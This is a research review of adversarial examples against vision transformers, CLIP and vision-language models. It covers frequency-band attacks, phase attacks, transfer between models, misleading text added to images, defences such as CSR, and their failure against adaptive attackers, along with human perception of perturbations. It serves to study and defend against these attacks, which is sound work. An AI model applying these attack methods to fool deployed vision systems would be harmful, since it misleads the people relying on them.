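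Smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations. The layer that turns patches into tokens applies the same weights to every patch, which makes it a convolution with a filter as wide as the patch. Giving each patch position its own weights moved the perturbations to even lower frequencies. None of these changes made the transformers robust. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of images in every version.

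### Attacking phase instead of pixels

If ordinary attacks mostly exploit fine detail, they may understate how fragile transformers are. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore attacked the spectrum directly. Their phase attack changes the phase $\phi$ of each wave and keeps its amplitude $M$:

$$x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\big\{M\,e^{\,j(\phi+\delta)}\big\}.$$

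A magnitude attack does the reverse, and a pixel attack adds a perturbation in the usual way. All three search for the change that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2-L(f(x'),y),$$

so a larger $\lambda$ gives a fainter perturbation. The team compared attacks that distorted the image by the same amount.

The pixel attack was the strongest of the three against two ResNets, while the phase attack was the strongest against two sizes of ViT and against Swin. At distortions large enough for most attacks to succeed, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel attacks but more vulnerable to phase and magnitude attacks. This pattern did not hold for perturbations of around one brightness step or less. DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet, probably because it had learned partly by imitating a convolutional network. A version trained without this imitation was more vulnerable to the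 phase attack, like the other transformers. The results were similar when all the networks had trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, so differences in pre-training data probably don't explain the pattern.

The phase attack has a built-in bias toward low frequencies. Shifting the phase of a wave with amplitude $A$ by an angle $\theta$ changes the picture by a wave of amplitude $2A\sin(\theta/2)$. If a low-frequency wave has an amplitude of 16 and a high-frequency wave has an amplitude of 1, a shift of 0.1 radians changes them by 1.6 and 0.1. But this bias can't be the whole explanation, because the attack distorted mainly high frequencies when its target was a ResNet-50 and mainly low frequencies when it targeted the other networks.

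Kim and colleagues also restricted the phase attack to one frequency band. Attacking only the highest frequencies was the least effective option against ViT-B/16, but against the ResNet-50 it was more effective than attacking all frequencies at once. An unrestricted attack can make any change that a restricted one can, so the search must sometimes have missed the best attack. The ranking of attacks may therefore partly reflect how easy each one is to optimise.

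A test without any attack supports the idea that transformers depend more on phase. Each test image combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another. ViT-B/16 assigned 33.9% of these images to the class of the picture that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for the ResNet-50. Both networks almost never chose the class of the picture that supplied the amplitudes. The ResNet-50 chose neither class for 97.9% of the images, so the test mainly shows that the transformer copes better with such strange images.

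Another of their tests is less informative. The team reduced all amplitudes by 90%, which only darkens the picture, because multiplying every amplitude by 0.1 multiplies every pixel by 0.1. ViT-B/16 kept 85.6% accuracy on these darker images, and the team counts this as evidence that amplitude matters less than phase.

### Filtering the attacked picture

Chen and colleagues filtered the whole attacked picture rather than the perturbation. When they kept only the lowest frequencies of CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack hardly affected convolutional networks, but three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with four different attacks.

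Even the faint part of the perturbation that survives such a filter therefore harmed the transformers. This could be because PGD put more energy at low frequencies or because the transformers were more sensitive there, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The gap kept growing as higher frequencies were restored, until accuracy on attacked pictures reached zero, so low frequencies account for only part of the damage.

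The team also swapped frequencies between clean and attacked versions of a picture, combining those inside a circle in the spectrum of one version with those outside it in the other. This is a better test than filtering because it doesn't remove content and blur the picture. In a ResNet-18 with standard training, the middle and high frequencies of the attacked picture accounted for most of the attack's effect, while in an adversarially trained one the low and middle frequencies did. The team reports this test only for the ResNet-18, although it would have been more convincing than filtering for transformers too.

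The CIFAR-10 pictures were also small. A 32-pixel picture contains only four patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so experimenters usually enlarge it first. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they handled this. If they enlarged the pictures to 224 pixels, the highest frequency in the originals, 16 cycles across the picture, would be low for the transformer, within the lowest seventh of the range it can receive.

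Except for Paul and Chen's spectra, these results agree fairly well. Transformers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples, but part of the vulnerability shifts to lower frequencies. The shift is clearest on CIFAR-10, where Ortega Caro and colleagues matched the models on data and accuracy. On ImageNet, it is harder to separate from differences in training and attacks.

### Is attention a low-pass filter?

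The usual explanation for the shift is that attention takes averages. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, using positive weights that add up to 1. If $X$ holds the tokens and $A$ the weights, the result is $AX$. Suppose two tokens have values 10 and 6, and each is averaged with a weight of 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on the other. The new values are 9.2 and 6.8. The mean is still 8, but each token's distance from it has shrunk from 2 to 1.2. Five such steps would leave about 8% of the original difference.

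*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that every attention matrix of this kind acts as a low-pass filter, whatever the picture, and that a stack of different ones does too. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) makes the same point by splitting the matrix for $n$ tokens into two parts,

$$A=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\Big(A-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big).$$

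The first part gives every token the overall mean, and the second adds each token's difference from that mean. In the example, the first part contributes 8 to both tokens, and the second contributes +1.2 to one and −1.2 to the other.

However, a transformer layer does more than average the tokens. It also multiplies the averages by learned weights and, in most designs, adds the result to the original tokens, as *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) explains. In the two-token example, this can be written as $X+wAX$, where $w$ is a single learned number.

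| | Mean | Distance from the mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokens | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Attention alone | 8 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Full update, $w=1$ | 16 | 3.2 | 0.20 |
| Full update, $w=-0.5$ | 4 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

With a negative weight, the layer strengthens differences relative to the mean, so it acts as a high-pass filter. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) describes both sides of this dispute, including the finding that transformers are not inherently low-pass filters. Measurements on trained networks fall between the two positions. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) reports that, in a transformer trained on ImageNet, attention layers almost always reduced the high frequencies of the internal representation, while the layers between them increased those frequencies. It also found that low-frequency noise harmed a transformer most, while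 high-frequency noise harmed a ResNet most.

A bigger problem is that attention averages over patches, not pixels. A picture 224 pixels wide has 14 patches in each row, so the fastest pattern that can alternate from token to token has seven cycles across the picture. Finer detail is stored within each token. A checkerboard of single pixels looks the same in every patch, so it gives every token the same value, ignoring the position information that the network adds. Averaging identical tokens doesn't change them, so attention preserves this pattern, the finest possible. A broad wave across the picture makes the patches differ, so averaging weakens it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that attention removes fine detail from pictures.

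The experiments with patch size also fit the explanation badly. Ortega Caro and colleagues found that smaller patches moved perturbations to higher frequencies. The explanation implies the opposite, because with smaller patches, more of the spectrum consists of differences between tokens. Attention can smooth these away, so the network should respond less to fine detail. The researchers also lowered the frequencies of the perturbations by changing only the patch layer. Both results suggest that the patch layer, with its shared filter, matters at least as much as attention.

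Results for MLP-Mixer give some support to the idea that attention protects against high-frequency perturbations. MLP-Mixer cuts pictures into the same patches as ViT-B/16 but mixes them without attention, and it was almost as fragile to these perturbations as the ResNet-50. However, ViT-B/16 was pre-trained on a larger dataset and MLP-Mixer was not. Attention was not enough to protect T2T-ViT-14, a transformer that also lacked this pre-training and that merges neighbouring tokens in its first layers. It kept only 3.1% accuracy under high-frequency perturbations at 0.01.

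### Do transformers learn the same non-robust features?

The strongest evidence for non-robust features is the fixed-rule experiment, in which a network learns from perturbed pictures with the wrong labels and still classifies ordinary photographs. No one seems to have published a repetition that uses vision transformers trained on labels, either to generate the perturbations or to learn from the perturbed pictures.

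The closest result is from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, which found that non-robust features were of little use to models trained by methods other than supervised learning. Its masked-image learner was a vision transformer, while its supervised and contrastive learners were ResNets. Because both the architecture and the training method differed, either could explain the masked-image learner's poor results, and those results don't show that a transformer trained on labels would also do poorly.

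Transfer between architectures gives indirect evidence, because Ilyas and colleagues predicted that perturbations transfer when two networks have learned similar non-robust features. Mahmood and colleagues tested pairs of networks on 1,000 images that both classified correctly, and recorded the best result from three attacks. The table shows how often perturbations made for one network fooled the other.

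| Direction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| From BiT to ViT-L/16 | 5.7% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| From ViT-L/16 to BiT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 34.3% |

These rates are low for such large budgets, which suggests that the two networks rely on rather different fragile patterns. Transfer was also generally low between BiT and ordinary ResNets, although both are convolutional, and on ImageNet adversarial examples transferred between two versions of BiT only 25% to 28% of the time. So training data, network size and other design choices probably matter too, not just whether a network uses attention or convolution.

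Shao, Shi and colleagues found the same asymmetry as in the table, using a one-step attack. They suggest it arises because perturbations made for convolutional networks rely on high-frequency patterns specific to one model, which they equate with non-robust features. But a pattern specific to one model would usually be a bug, not a non-robust feature. A simpler possibility is that the transformer was less sensitive to perturbations not made for it, just as it was less sensitive to single waves in Paul and Chen's test.

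Transformers seem to respond to some of the moderately fragile patterns that convolutional networks use. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust networks are better sources for targeted attacks, including when the targets are transformers.

Running the fixed-rule experiment across both architectures would settle much of this. Researchers could train a ResNet and a transformer to the same accuracy on the same pictures, make a relabelled dataset from each, and train new networks of both kinds on each dataset. If a new ResNet learned to classify ordinary photographs from the transformer's perturbations alone, the transformer must have used non-robust features that a convolutional network can also learn. If each dataset worked only for the kind of network used to make it, the features would still be real, but which ones a network uses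 would depend heavily on its architecture.

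## Do the findings hold for CLIP and other vision-language models?

Many vision-language models process images with a vision transformer built for another purpose, often the one from CLIP. *Robust CLIP* gives LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about images, as examples. The complete model inherits much of this transformer's vulnerability or robustness to adversarial examples. The frequency findings carry over less clearly. CLIP seems most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, but low-frequency attacks on a complete vision-language model worked about as well as high-frequency ones.

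### From the encoder to the language model

LLaVA-1.5 has three parts. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors. A small projection network converts these into visual tokens, which have the same form as the language model's representations of words. The language model, Vicuna, then produces an answer from the visual tokens and the user's question. Standard training adjusts the projection network and the language model but leaves the encoder unchanged.

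The language model never receives the pixels. Let $g$ be the encoder, $q$ the projection, and $h=q(g(x+\delta))$ the visual tokens. An attack on the answer then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_g^\top J_q^\top\,\nabla_h L ,$$

where $J_g$ and $J_q$ are the matrices of derivatives of the two networks. If the encoder doesn't respond to a perturbation, the answer can't change, whatever language model comes next. This alone doesn't make the encoder the weak part, because a language model could also magnify tiny changes in the tokens.

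Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared the visual tokens of attacked and clean pictures. The cosine similarity between the two sets of tokens, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.53 with the ordinary CLIP encoder and about 0.95 in their most robust model. So with ordinary CLIP, the attack had already greatly changed the tokens before the language model processed them.

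### Which encoders carry their robustness over?

The same team replaced LLaVA's encoder with several robust ones and trained the rest of the model as usual, on clean pictures only. The table shows average results for two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with a strong set of attacks at 8/255. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones.

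| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

FARE is a version of CLIP with some adversarial training on ImageNet that keeps its embeddings close to the original ones. The ViT-B/16 was adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. Both AdvXL encoders were adversarially trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, and AdvXL-G then had further adversarial training on ImageNet.

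Only the encoder's weights came from adversarial training, so this is good evidence that a vision-language model can inherit its encoder's robustness. It is weaker evidence for the team's explanation that training on pictures with text matters more than scale. The ViT-B/16 saw no captions, but it was also smaller and had far less training data. Adversarially training an encoder on the same number of web pictures without captions would separate the effect of captions from that of scale. AdvXLCLIP-L did better than the larger AdvXL-G, so the extra ImageNet training probably hurt.

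*Double Visual Defense* (2025) also found that adversarial training from the start of CLIP's pre-training makes LLaVA-type models more robust.

Adversarially training the language model did not make up for a non-robust image encoder. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained the projection and language model but kept ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the strongest attacks was zero. With the more robust AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1.

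### CLIP's sensitivity to middle and high frequencies

CLIP represents each picture and each caption as a single vector, its embedding. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* tests how stable these embeddings are. For a picture $x$, an encoder $f$ and a low-pass filter $G_r$ of radius $r$, it computes

$$C(x)=\cos\big(f(x),\,f(G_r x)\big).$$

On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the similarity stayed high even under strong filtering, both for clean pictures and for pictures with random noise of up to 4/255. For attacked pictures, it dropped sharply as the filter removed middle and high frequencies, even when the perturbation was only 1/255. The same pattern appeared on fifteen other datasets.

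So the attacks' effect on the embedding depended on those frequencies. The noise control shows that adding fine detail is not enough to make an embedding unstable. The paper also concludes that CLIP gives too much predictive weight to middle and high frequencies, but being sensitive to changes in those frequencies is not the same as relying on them. If CLIP relied heavily on them in ordinary pictures, filtering them out would have changed the clean embeddings too. In the same paper, a plain low-pass filter lowered CLIP's average accuracy on 16 clean datasets from 63.6% to 56.7%, which suggests that CLIP relies on those frequencies somewhat, but not heavily.

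The team also reports that about 90% of the energy in CLIP's loss gradient lies at middle and high frequencies. A completely flat spectrum would give the same figure if "low" means inside a circle with a radius of 40 cycles, the size of the filter used in the paper's defence. On a picture 224 pixels wide, this circle holds 10% of all frequencies, which leaves 90% outside it. For a version of CLIP that takes pictures 336 pixels wide, a flat spectrum would have 95.5% of its energy outside the circle, and the team reports 94.8%. If the team drew the line near 40 cycles, the gradient is about equally strong at every frequency.

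The low-frequency attacks on CLIP left visible wavy patterns and needed a budget of about 16/255 to match high-frequency attacks at 2/255. Part of this eightfold difference may come from the size of the bands. Under an l2 budget, the first-order effect of an attack is proportional to the length of the gradient within its band. If the gradient is spread evenly over all frequencies, the circle above gives lengths of $\sqrt{0.10}\approx0.32$ for low frequencies and $\sqrt{0.90}\approx0.95$ for the rest, a threefold difference. This is only a rough guide because the attacks used an l-infinity budget. Comparing bands with equal numbers of frequencies, as Sharma and colleagues did, would show how much of the difference remains when band size is not a factor.

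The paper's theoretical argument doesn't settle this. It shows that an attack conflicts with the goal of keeping $f(x)$ close to $f(G_rx)$. With $P$ for the matching high-pass filter and $J$ for the encoder's derivatives, the conflict is

$$-\|J P\delta\|_2^2 .$$

If a perturbation has only low frequencies, $P\delta$ is close to zero and the conflict disappears. The proof's conclusion depends on the assumption that effective attacks are high-frequency, which is what the proof is meant to explain.

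### A defence based on the filter

The team turned the stability test into a defence called CSR. If filtering changes a picture's embedding too much, CSR treats the picture as attacked. It then adjusts the pixels in three small steps, moving the embedding towards the filtered picture's and away from the attacked picture's. Under PGD at 1/255, CSR raised average accuracy on the 16 datasets from about 1% to 58.1%, and it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 0.7 points.

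Some of these accuracies are higher than expected. On a dataset of aircraft types, for example, CSR reached 31.2% on attacked pictures but only 22.7% on clean ones. The paper suggests that attacked pictures contain information about the decision boundary. A more specific explanation is that the attack uses the correct label to decide which way to push the embedding, so reversing the push can reveal that label. The results on ImageNet at 4/255 fit this explanation. Accuracy was 60.3% against an attack that pushed embeddings away from the correct label's text, compared with 46.9% against a PGD attack aimed at a chosen wrong label and 49.7% against one that used no label.

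The reported tests do not include an attacker who knows about CSR and plans around it. This matters because filter defences have failed against such attackers before. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* reports that attacks designed around the defence greatly weakened a range of CLIP defences across 13 datasets. It attributes this to their reliance on a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, as CSR's similarity score is. *FPT-Noise* (2025), another CLIP defence, also assumes an attacker who has the model's weights but doesn't know about the defence.

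Malik and colleagues used a simpler defence, which adds random noise to the picture before the model processes it. The noise still helped against an attacker who expected it and averaged over many noisy copies, but the researchers say it does not protect against attackers with full knowledge of the defence.

CSR also fails when its assumption about frequencies is wrong. An attack that adjusts the colours of the whole picture lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 2.2%, and CSR raised it only to 3.7%. Low-pass filtering doesn't remove these colour changes. They fall outside the usual perturbation budget, so they don't contradict the comparison between 2/255 and 16/255, but they show that CLIP has serious weaknesses at low frequencies.

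### Do complete models behave differently?

*Same Answer, Different Representations* tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, on 400 multiple-choice questions about pictures from the SEED-Bench benchmark. At 8/255, the success rate was 79% for low-frequency attacks, 82% for high-frequency attacks and 81% for unrestricted ones. The gap between the low- and high-frequency attacks is 13 questions, which is small enough to be due to chance. The paper concludes that the model is sensitive across the spectrum and does not depend mainly on low frequencies.

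This result may be consistent with the eightfold difference for CLIP, because the CLIP study compared the budgets needed for equal damage, while the Qwen3-VL study compared the damage at equal budgets. If the eightfold ratio held for Qwen3-VL, a low-frequency attack at 8/255 would do as much damage as a high-frequency one at 1/255. That could be enough for a 79% success rate, since unrestricted PGD at 1/255 already reduces CLIP's average accuracy to about 1%. At 8/255, both kinds of attack may be close to their maximum effect.

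The studies also used different models and tasks. An attack on Qwen3-VL only has to make the model choose a different listed option, while an attack on CLIP has to move its embedding. Qwen3-VL got only 61.7% of the benchmark's questions right without any attack, so many of its choices between options may have been close. The low-frequency attack on Qwen3-VL may also have contained some higher frequencies, because each step cut the perturbation back to the budget after filtering it. The paper's spectra show well-separated bands, so this effect was probably small.

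A fair test would use the same bands, with equal numbers of frequencies, on both CLIP and a LLaVA model built on it. Researchers would raise the budget gradually from well below 1/255 and record the budget at which each attack changes half of the answers. If low-frequency attacks needed about eight times the budget in both models, the two studies would agree. If the ratio was eight for CLIP but close to one for LLaVA, the language model or the task would be responsible for the difference. Repeating the test on Qwen3-VL would show whether its encoder differs from CLIP's.

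The study's other two frequency experiments are harder to interpret. Adding random noise at low, high or all frequencies changed about half of Qwen3-VL's answers, at noise levels from 1/255 to 16/255. Yet rotating the pictures changed only 12.2% of the same model's answers, and noise had little effect on clean performance in Malik and colleagues' LLaVA experiments. Why such faint noise would change more answers than a rotation is unclear.

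The third experiment removed frequencies step by step and recorded the smallest cut-off at which the answer changed. This measure makes sense for a high-pass filter, where a small cut-off removes little, but it is not very informative for a low-pass filter, where the smallest cut-off removes nearly the whole picture. The paper interprets changes at small cut-offs as a sign that the model depends on high frequencies, but they could equally mean that the model keeps its answer until most of the detail is gone. A more useful result is that the model's preference for its chosen answer usually weakened gradually before the answer changed, whether the filter removed high or low frequencies.

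### Larger models are not more stable

The same paper tested whether larger models give more stable answers. It used ordinary changes to pictures, such as shifts, crops, rotations and added text, rather than attacks or frequency filters. The table's third column shows how often adding text such as "Answer is B" changed the model's answer, and the last column shows the share of pictures for which at least one change of any kind altered the answer.

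| Model | Accuracy | Changed by misleading text | Changed by anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

In all three families, the smallest model was the least accurate and the most stable. Stability didn't fall steadily with size, though, since Qwen3-VL-8B was about as stable as the 2B version. The 32B version was less stable than the three smaller ones, but it scored only 44.1% under this grading method, so the team doesn't rely on that result.

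A model may give stable answers only because it mostly ignores the picture. This could be true of LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, which was right only a third of the time. Larger models may also be better at reading the added text. Misleading text changed 19.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, compared with 6.4% for random letters and 4.3% for empty boxes, so most of the effect came from the text's meaning. These results don't show how model size affects vulnerability to adversarial perturbations at any frequency.

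### Texture, shape and printed words

If CLIP recognises objects mainly by fine texture, this could help explain its sensitivity to high frequencies. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, conclude that CLIP's encoder relies too much on local textures, such as traces of text, and too little on the overall content of a picture. They tested 22 models on pictures of objects with the wrong word attached, unaltered photographs that an older network had misclassified, and generated pictures of animals in odd situations.

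When a picture contained a misleading word, the highlighted area in CLIP's heat maps moved from the object to the word. Switching off a single attention head, a unit that mixes information between image patches, could change accuracy on these pictures by more than 15%. The other two sets of pictures showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

This is good evidence that CLIP uses printed words, but not that it relies on texture in the usual sense. People recognise words by the shapes of their letters, and a word on a label can be large and easy to see. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* claims nearly the opposite, that large-scale pre-training gives CLIP a strong bias towards shape. Neither study tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Clean embeddings remain stable under low-pass filtering, which is evidence against a heavy reliance on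 fine texture, though coarser textures could pass through the filter.

Versions of CLIP made robust by adversarial training did worse than ordinary CLIP on the objects with wrong words (31.6% accuracy) and on the misclassified photographs (34.2%). SigLIP2, a newer image-text model, did best overall. Jia and colleagues call the weakness of robust CLIP a serious risk. This weakness is less surprising if a printed word counts as a robust feature. Words on objects often do describe them, and changing pixels by a few brightness steps can't erase large letters, so adversarial training does not train a model to ignore printed words.

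### Are these non-robust features?

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* calls the patterns behind CLIP's sensitivity non-robust features, citing Ilyas and colleagues. Its experiments can't show that they are, because they don't test whether the patterns predict the label in natural pictures. The fixed-rule experiment does test this, but none of these studies on vision-language models repeated it. A new version could use CLIP to make the perturbations. Filtering the perturbations before training the new classifier would also show which frequencies carried the useful information.

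CLIP loses accuracy when it is adversarially fine-tuned, but this is only weak evidence that it relies on useful non-robust features. Its average accuracy on the 16 clean datasets fell from 63.6% to 50.1% with FARE, and to 43.6% with a similar method, TeCoA. Losing those features would lower accuracy, but so would forgetting what CLIP had learned from its much broader original data, since both methods trained on ImageNet. Large-scale adversarial training seems to avoid most of the loss. On one captioning dataset, LLaVA scored 122.7 on clean pictures with the largest AdvXLCLIP encoder and 121.3 with ordinary CLIP. However, the robust encoder was bigger, which may have made up for any features it lost.

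Transfer between separately trained encoders is better evidence that different models share fragile patterns. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, but perturbations made with a group of other models reduced its captioning accuracy to 18%. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* also cites several earlier attacks that used CLIP to mislead commercial models whose weights are secret. But the perturbations for Qwen2.5-VL were as large as 16/255 and the attack was designed to transfer, so the result is weak evidence about how much these models share when perturbations are smaller.

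## What do the findings show about how models and people see differently?

People and image models respond to some of the same faint patterns, but the models give them far more weight. In one experiment with perturbations of 2/255, a network's choices agreed with the perturbation 85% of the time and people's choices agreed 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Models also treat some pictures as nearly identical even though they look completely different to a person. Spatial frequency explains only part of this gap, and adversarial training narrows it in some respects and widens it in others.

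### When is a pattern invisible?

Whether a person notices a faint pattern depends on its colour, brightness and area, as well as its frequency and the background texture. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) uses test patterns that vary in all of these properties.

The apparent size of the pictures also differs between experiments. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, analysed experiments in which photographs 224 pixels wide filled three degrees of the visual field. The finest wave in such a photograph has about 37 cycles per degree, close to the limit of human vision. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed pictures that filled 14.2 degrees. At that size, the same wave would have about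 8 cycles per degree, which people can easily see.

Even a very faint pattern can be visible. A wave with an amplitude of 2/255 on a mid-grey background has a contrast of about 1.6%, ignoring how the screen converts pixel values into light. People can detect contrasts below 1% at the frequencies they see best, so they might see this wave on plain grey, where no texture hides it.

Wolff and colleagues explain that showing an image briefly shifts human sensitivity towards lower frequencies, and that at 200 milliseconds the visual system works roughly like a low-pass filter. The eye also sees fine detail well only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, while a network receives every pixel equally sharply.

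Elsayed and colleagues argue that the definition of an adversarial example shouldn't require the perturbation to be invisible. If it did, nobody could make one for people, because changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the original picture, and they use perturbations that generally wouldn't change the answer of someone with unlimited time.

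### The band people use to recognise objects

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies matter when people and networks recognise objects.

1. Take ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, turn them grey and reduce their contrast to 20%.
2. Add random noise confined to one octave. The team used seven octaves, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per picture, and four strengths of noise.
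3. For each octave, find the strength of noise that lowers accuracy to 50%.
4. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the sensitivities. The curve is called the observer's channel, and its width at half its height is the bandwidth.

Fourteen people took the test online with no time limit. Their channel was 1.00 octave wide, and noise between about 28 and 56 cycles per picture typically disrupted recognition most. Earlier research had found similarly narrow channels for recognising letters and detecting striped patterns.

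All 76 networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and networks trained without labels, had wider channels than people do. The widths ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The widest is almost six times the human width, although the paper's summary gives the range as two to four times. Noise at frequencies above and below the human channel, which people can ignore, therefore disrupts the networks.

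Adversarial training increased the difference between models and people. The team compared versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in the budget used for adversarial training, and bandwidth grew as robustness increased. This intervention is evidence against the simple view that robust networks see as people do.

However, the measured width may partly reflect overall sensitivity. The team scored an octave as zero if even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%. If a network becomes more sensitive to all noise, more octaves score above zero, and the fitted curve can widen even if the network's preference among frequencies stays the same. The pictures' low contrast could contribute, since Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers accuracy in simulated fog, which also reduces contrast.

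Subramanian and colleagues also found that bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity together explained 51% of the differences between networks in shape bias, the tendency to follow shape when shape and texture disagree. Among the adversarially trained networks, the same three properties explained 66% of the differences in accuracy under PGD. But there were only about ten of these networks, all versions of one architecture, so three properties could fit their accuracies fairly well by chance.

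The paper suggests that narrower channels might make networks more robust, but its own adversarially trained networks are evidence against this. Shao and colleagues also found that steering networks towards the human band made them less robust. When they scrambled only that band in the training pictures, robustness fell, but by less than when they scrambled everything below 3.5 cycles per picture.

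### Are robust networks more like brains?

A wider channel is compatible with the evidence that robust networks rely on low frequencies, because adding noise measures sensitivity and filtering measures reliance. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results even in people.

In some comparisons, robust networks resemble the brain more closely than standard networks do. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, cite studies in which adversarial training made networks' activity more similar to that of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that recognises objects. They also describe a finding from *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) that single units deep in robust networks are about as sensitive to attack as recording sites in the corresponding part of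 the monkey brain.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found no such advantage. For each pair of classes, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction in a network's or brain's representation that best separates the two. A picture's position along that direction measures how car-like the picture is in that representation. They then correlated these positions between two networks or brains, separately within each class, so the result depends on agreement about individual pictures rather than overall accuracy.

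| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 standard networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with 9 robust networks | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks agree with one another but did not bring them closer to the monkeys. Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less like the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70. The study used only two monkeys and recorded 100 neurons from each. It also measured only what separates two classes, so a robust network could still match the brain better in other respects.

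Frequency preferences don't seem to make networks more brain-like either. When Shao and colleagues steered these preferences, the networks' representations became little or no more similar to activity in human visual cortex, while training directly on brain data had a much larger effect. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) likewise reports that frequency filtering can't fully explain the sensitivities of a network trained partly on monkey brain data. That network responded more to the salient parts of a picture, though the evidence is only correlational.

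### Can adversarial perturbations influence people?

Elsayed and colleagues gave each of ten networks a layer that blurred pictures as the eye does, then made perturbations of 32/255 that fooled all ten at once. They showed the perturbed pictures to 38 people for about 70 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down. Many people did the task for more than one pair of classes, which gave 91 comparisons. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the adversarial perturbation than with the upside-down one.

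In a second condition, neither choice was correct. For example, participants might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. Participants chose the class the attacker had targeted more than half the time in all three groups of pictures, which is hard to explain by a general loss of image quality.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) re-examined the result in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made more errors with the adversarial perturbations than with the control, 13.5% against 8.9%. Some of the original effect could therefore come from perturbations that covered important parts of the animal.

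The team then designed a fairer test with smaller perturbations. They showed people two versions of the same picture, perturbed towards different classes, and asked which looked more like one of those classes. For example, one version of an omelette picture might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments, and they could look at the pictures for as long as they wanted.

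At a perturbation budget of 2/255, people chose the version that matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations. The human effect was reliable and grew with the budget. A general difference in picture quality can't explain it, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question. But the design removes any help from the visible object, so the result shows that people can pick up the signal, not that it affects ordinary recognition.

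Perturbations made with robust networks can affect people much more strongly. Gaziv and colleagues used networks adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 3 to make perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 30. At the largest size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in part of a real picture of the target category. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as they disrupted the robust networks.

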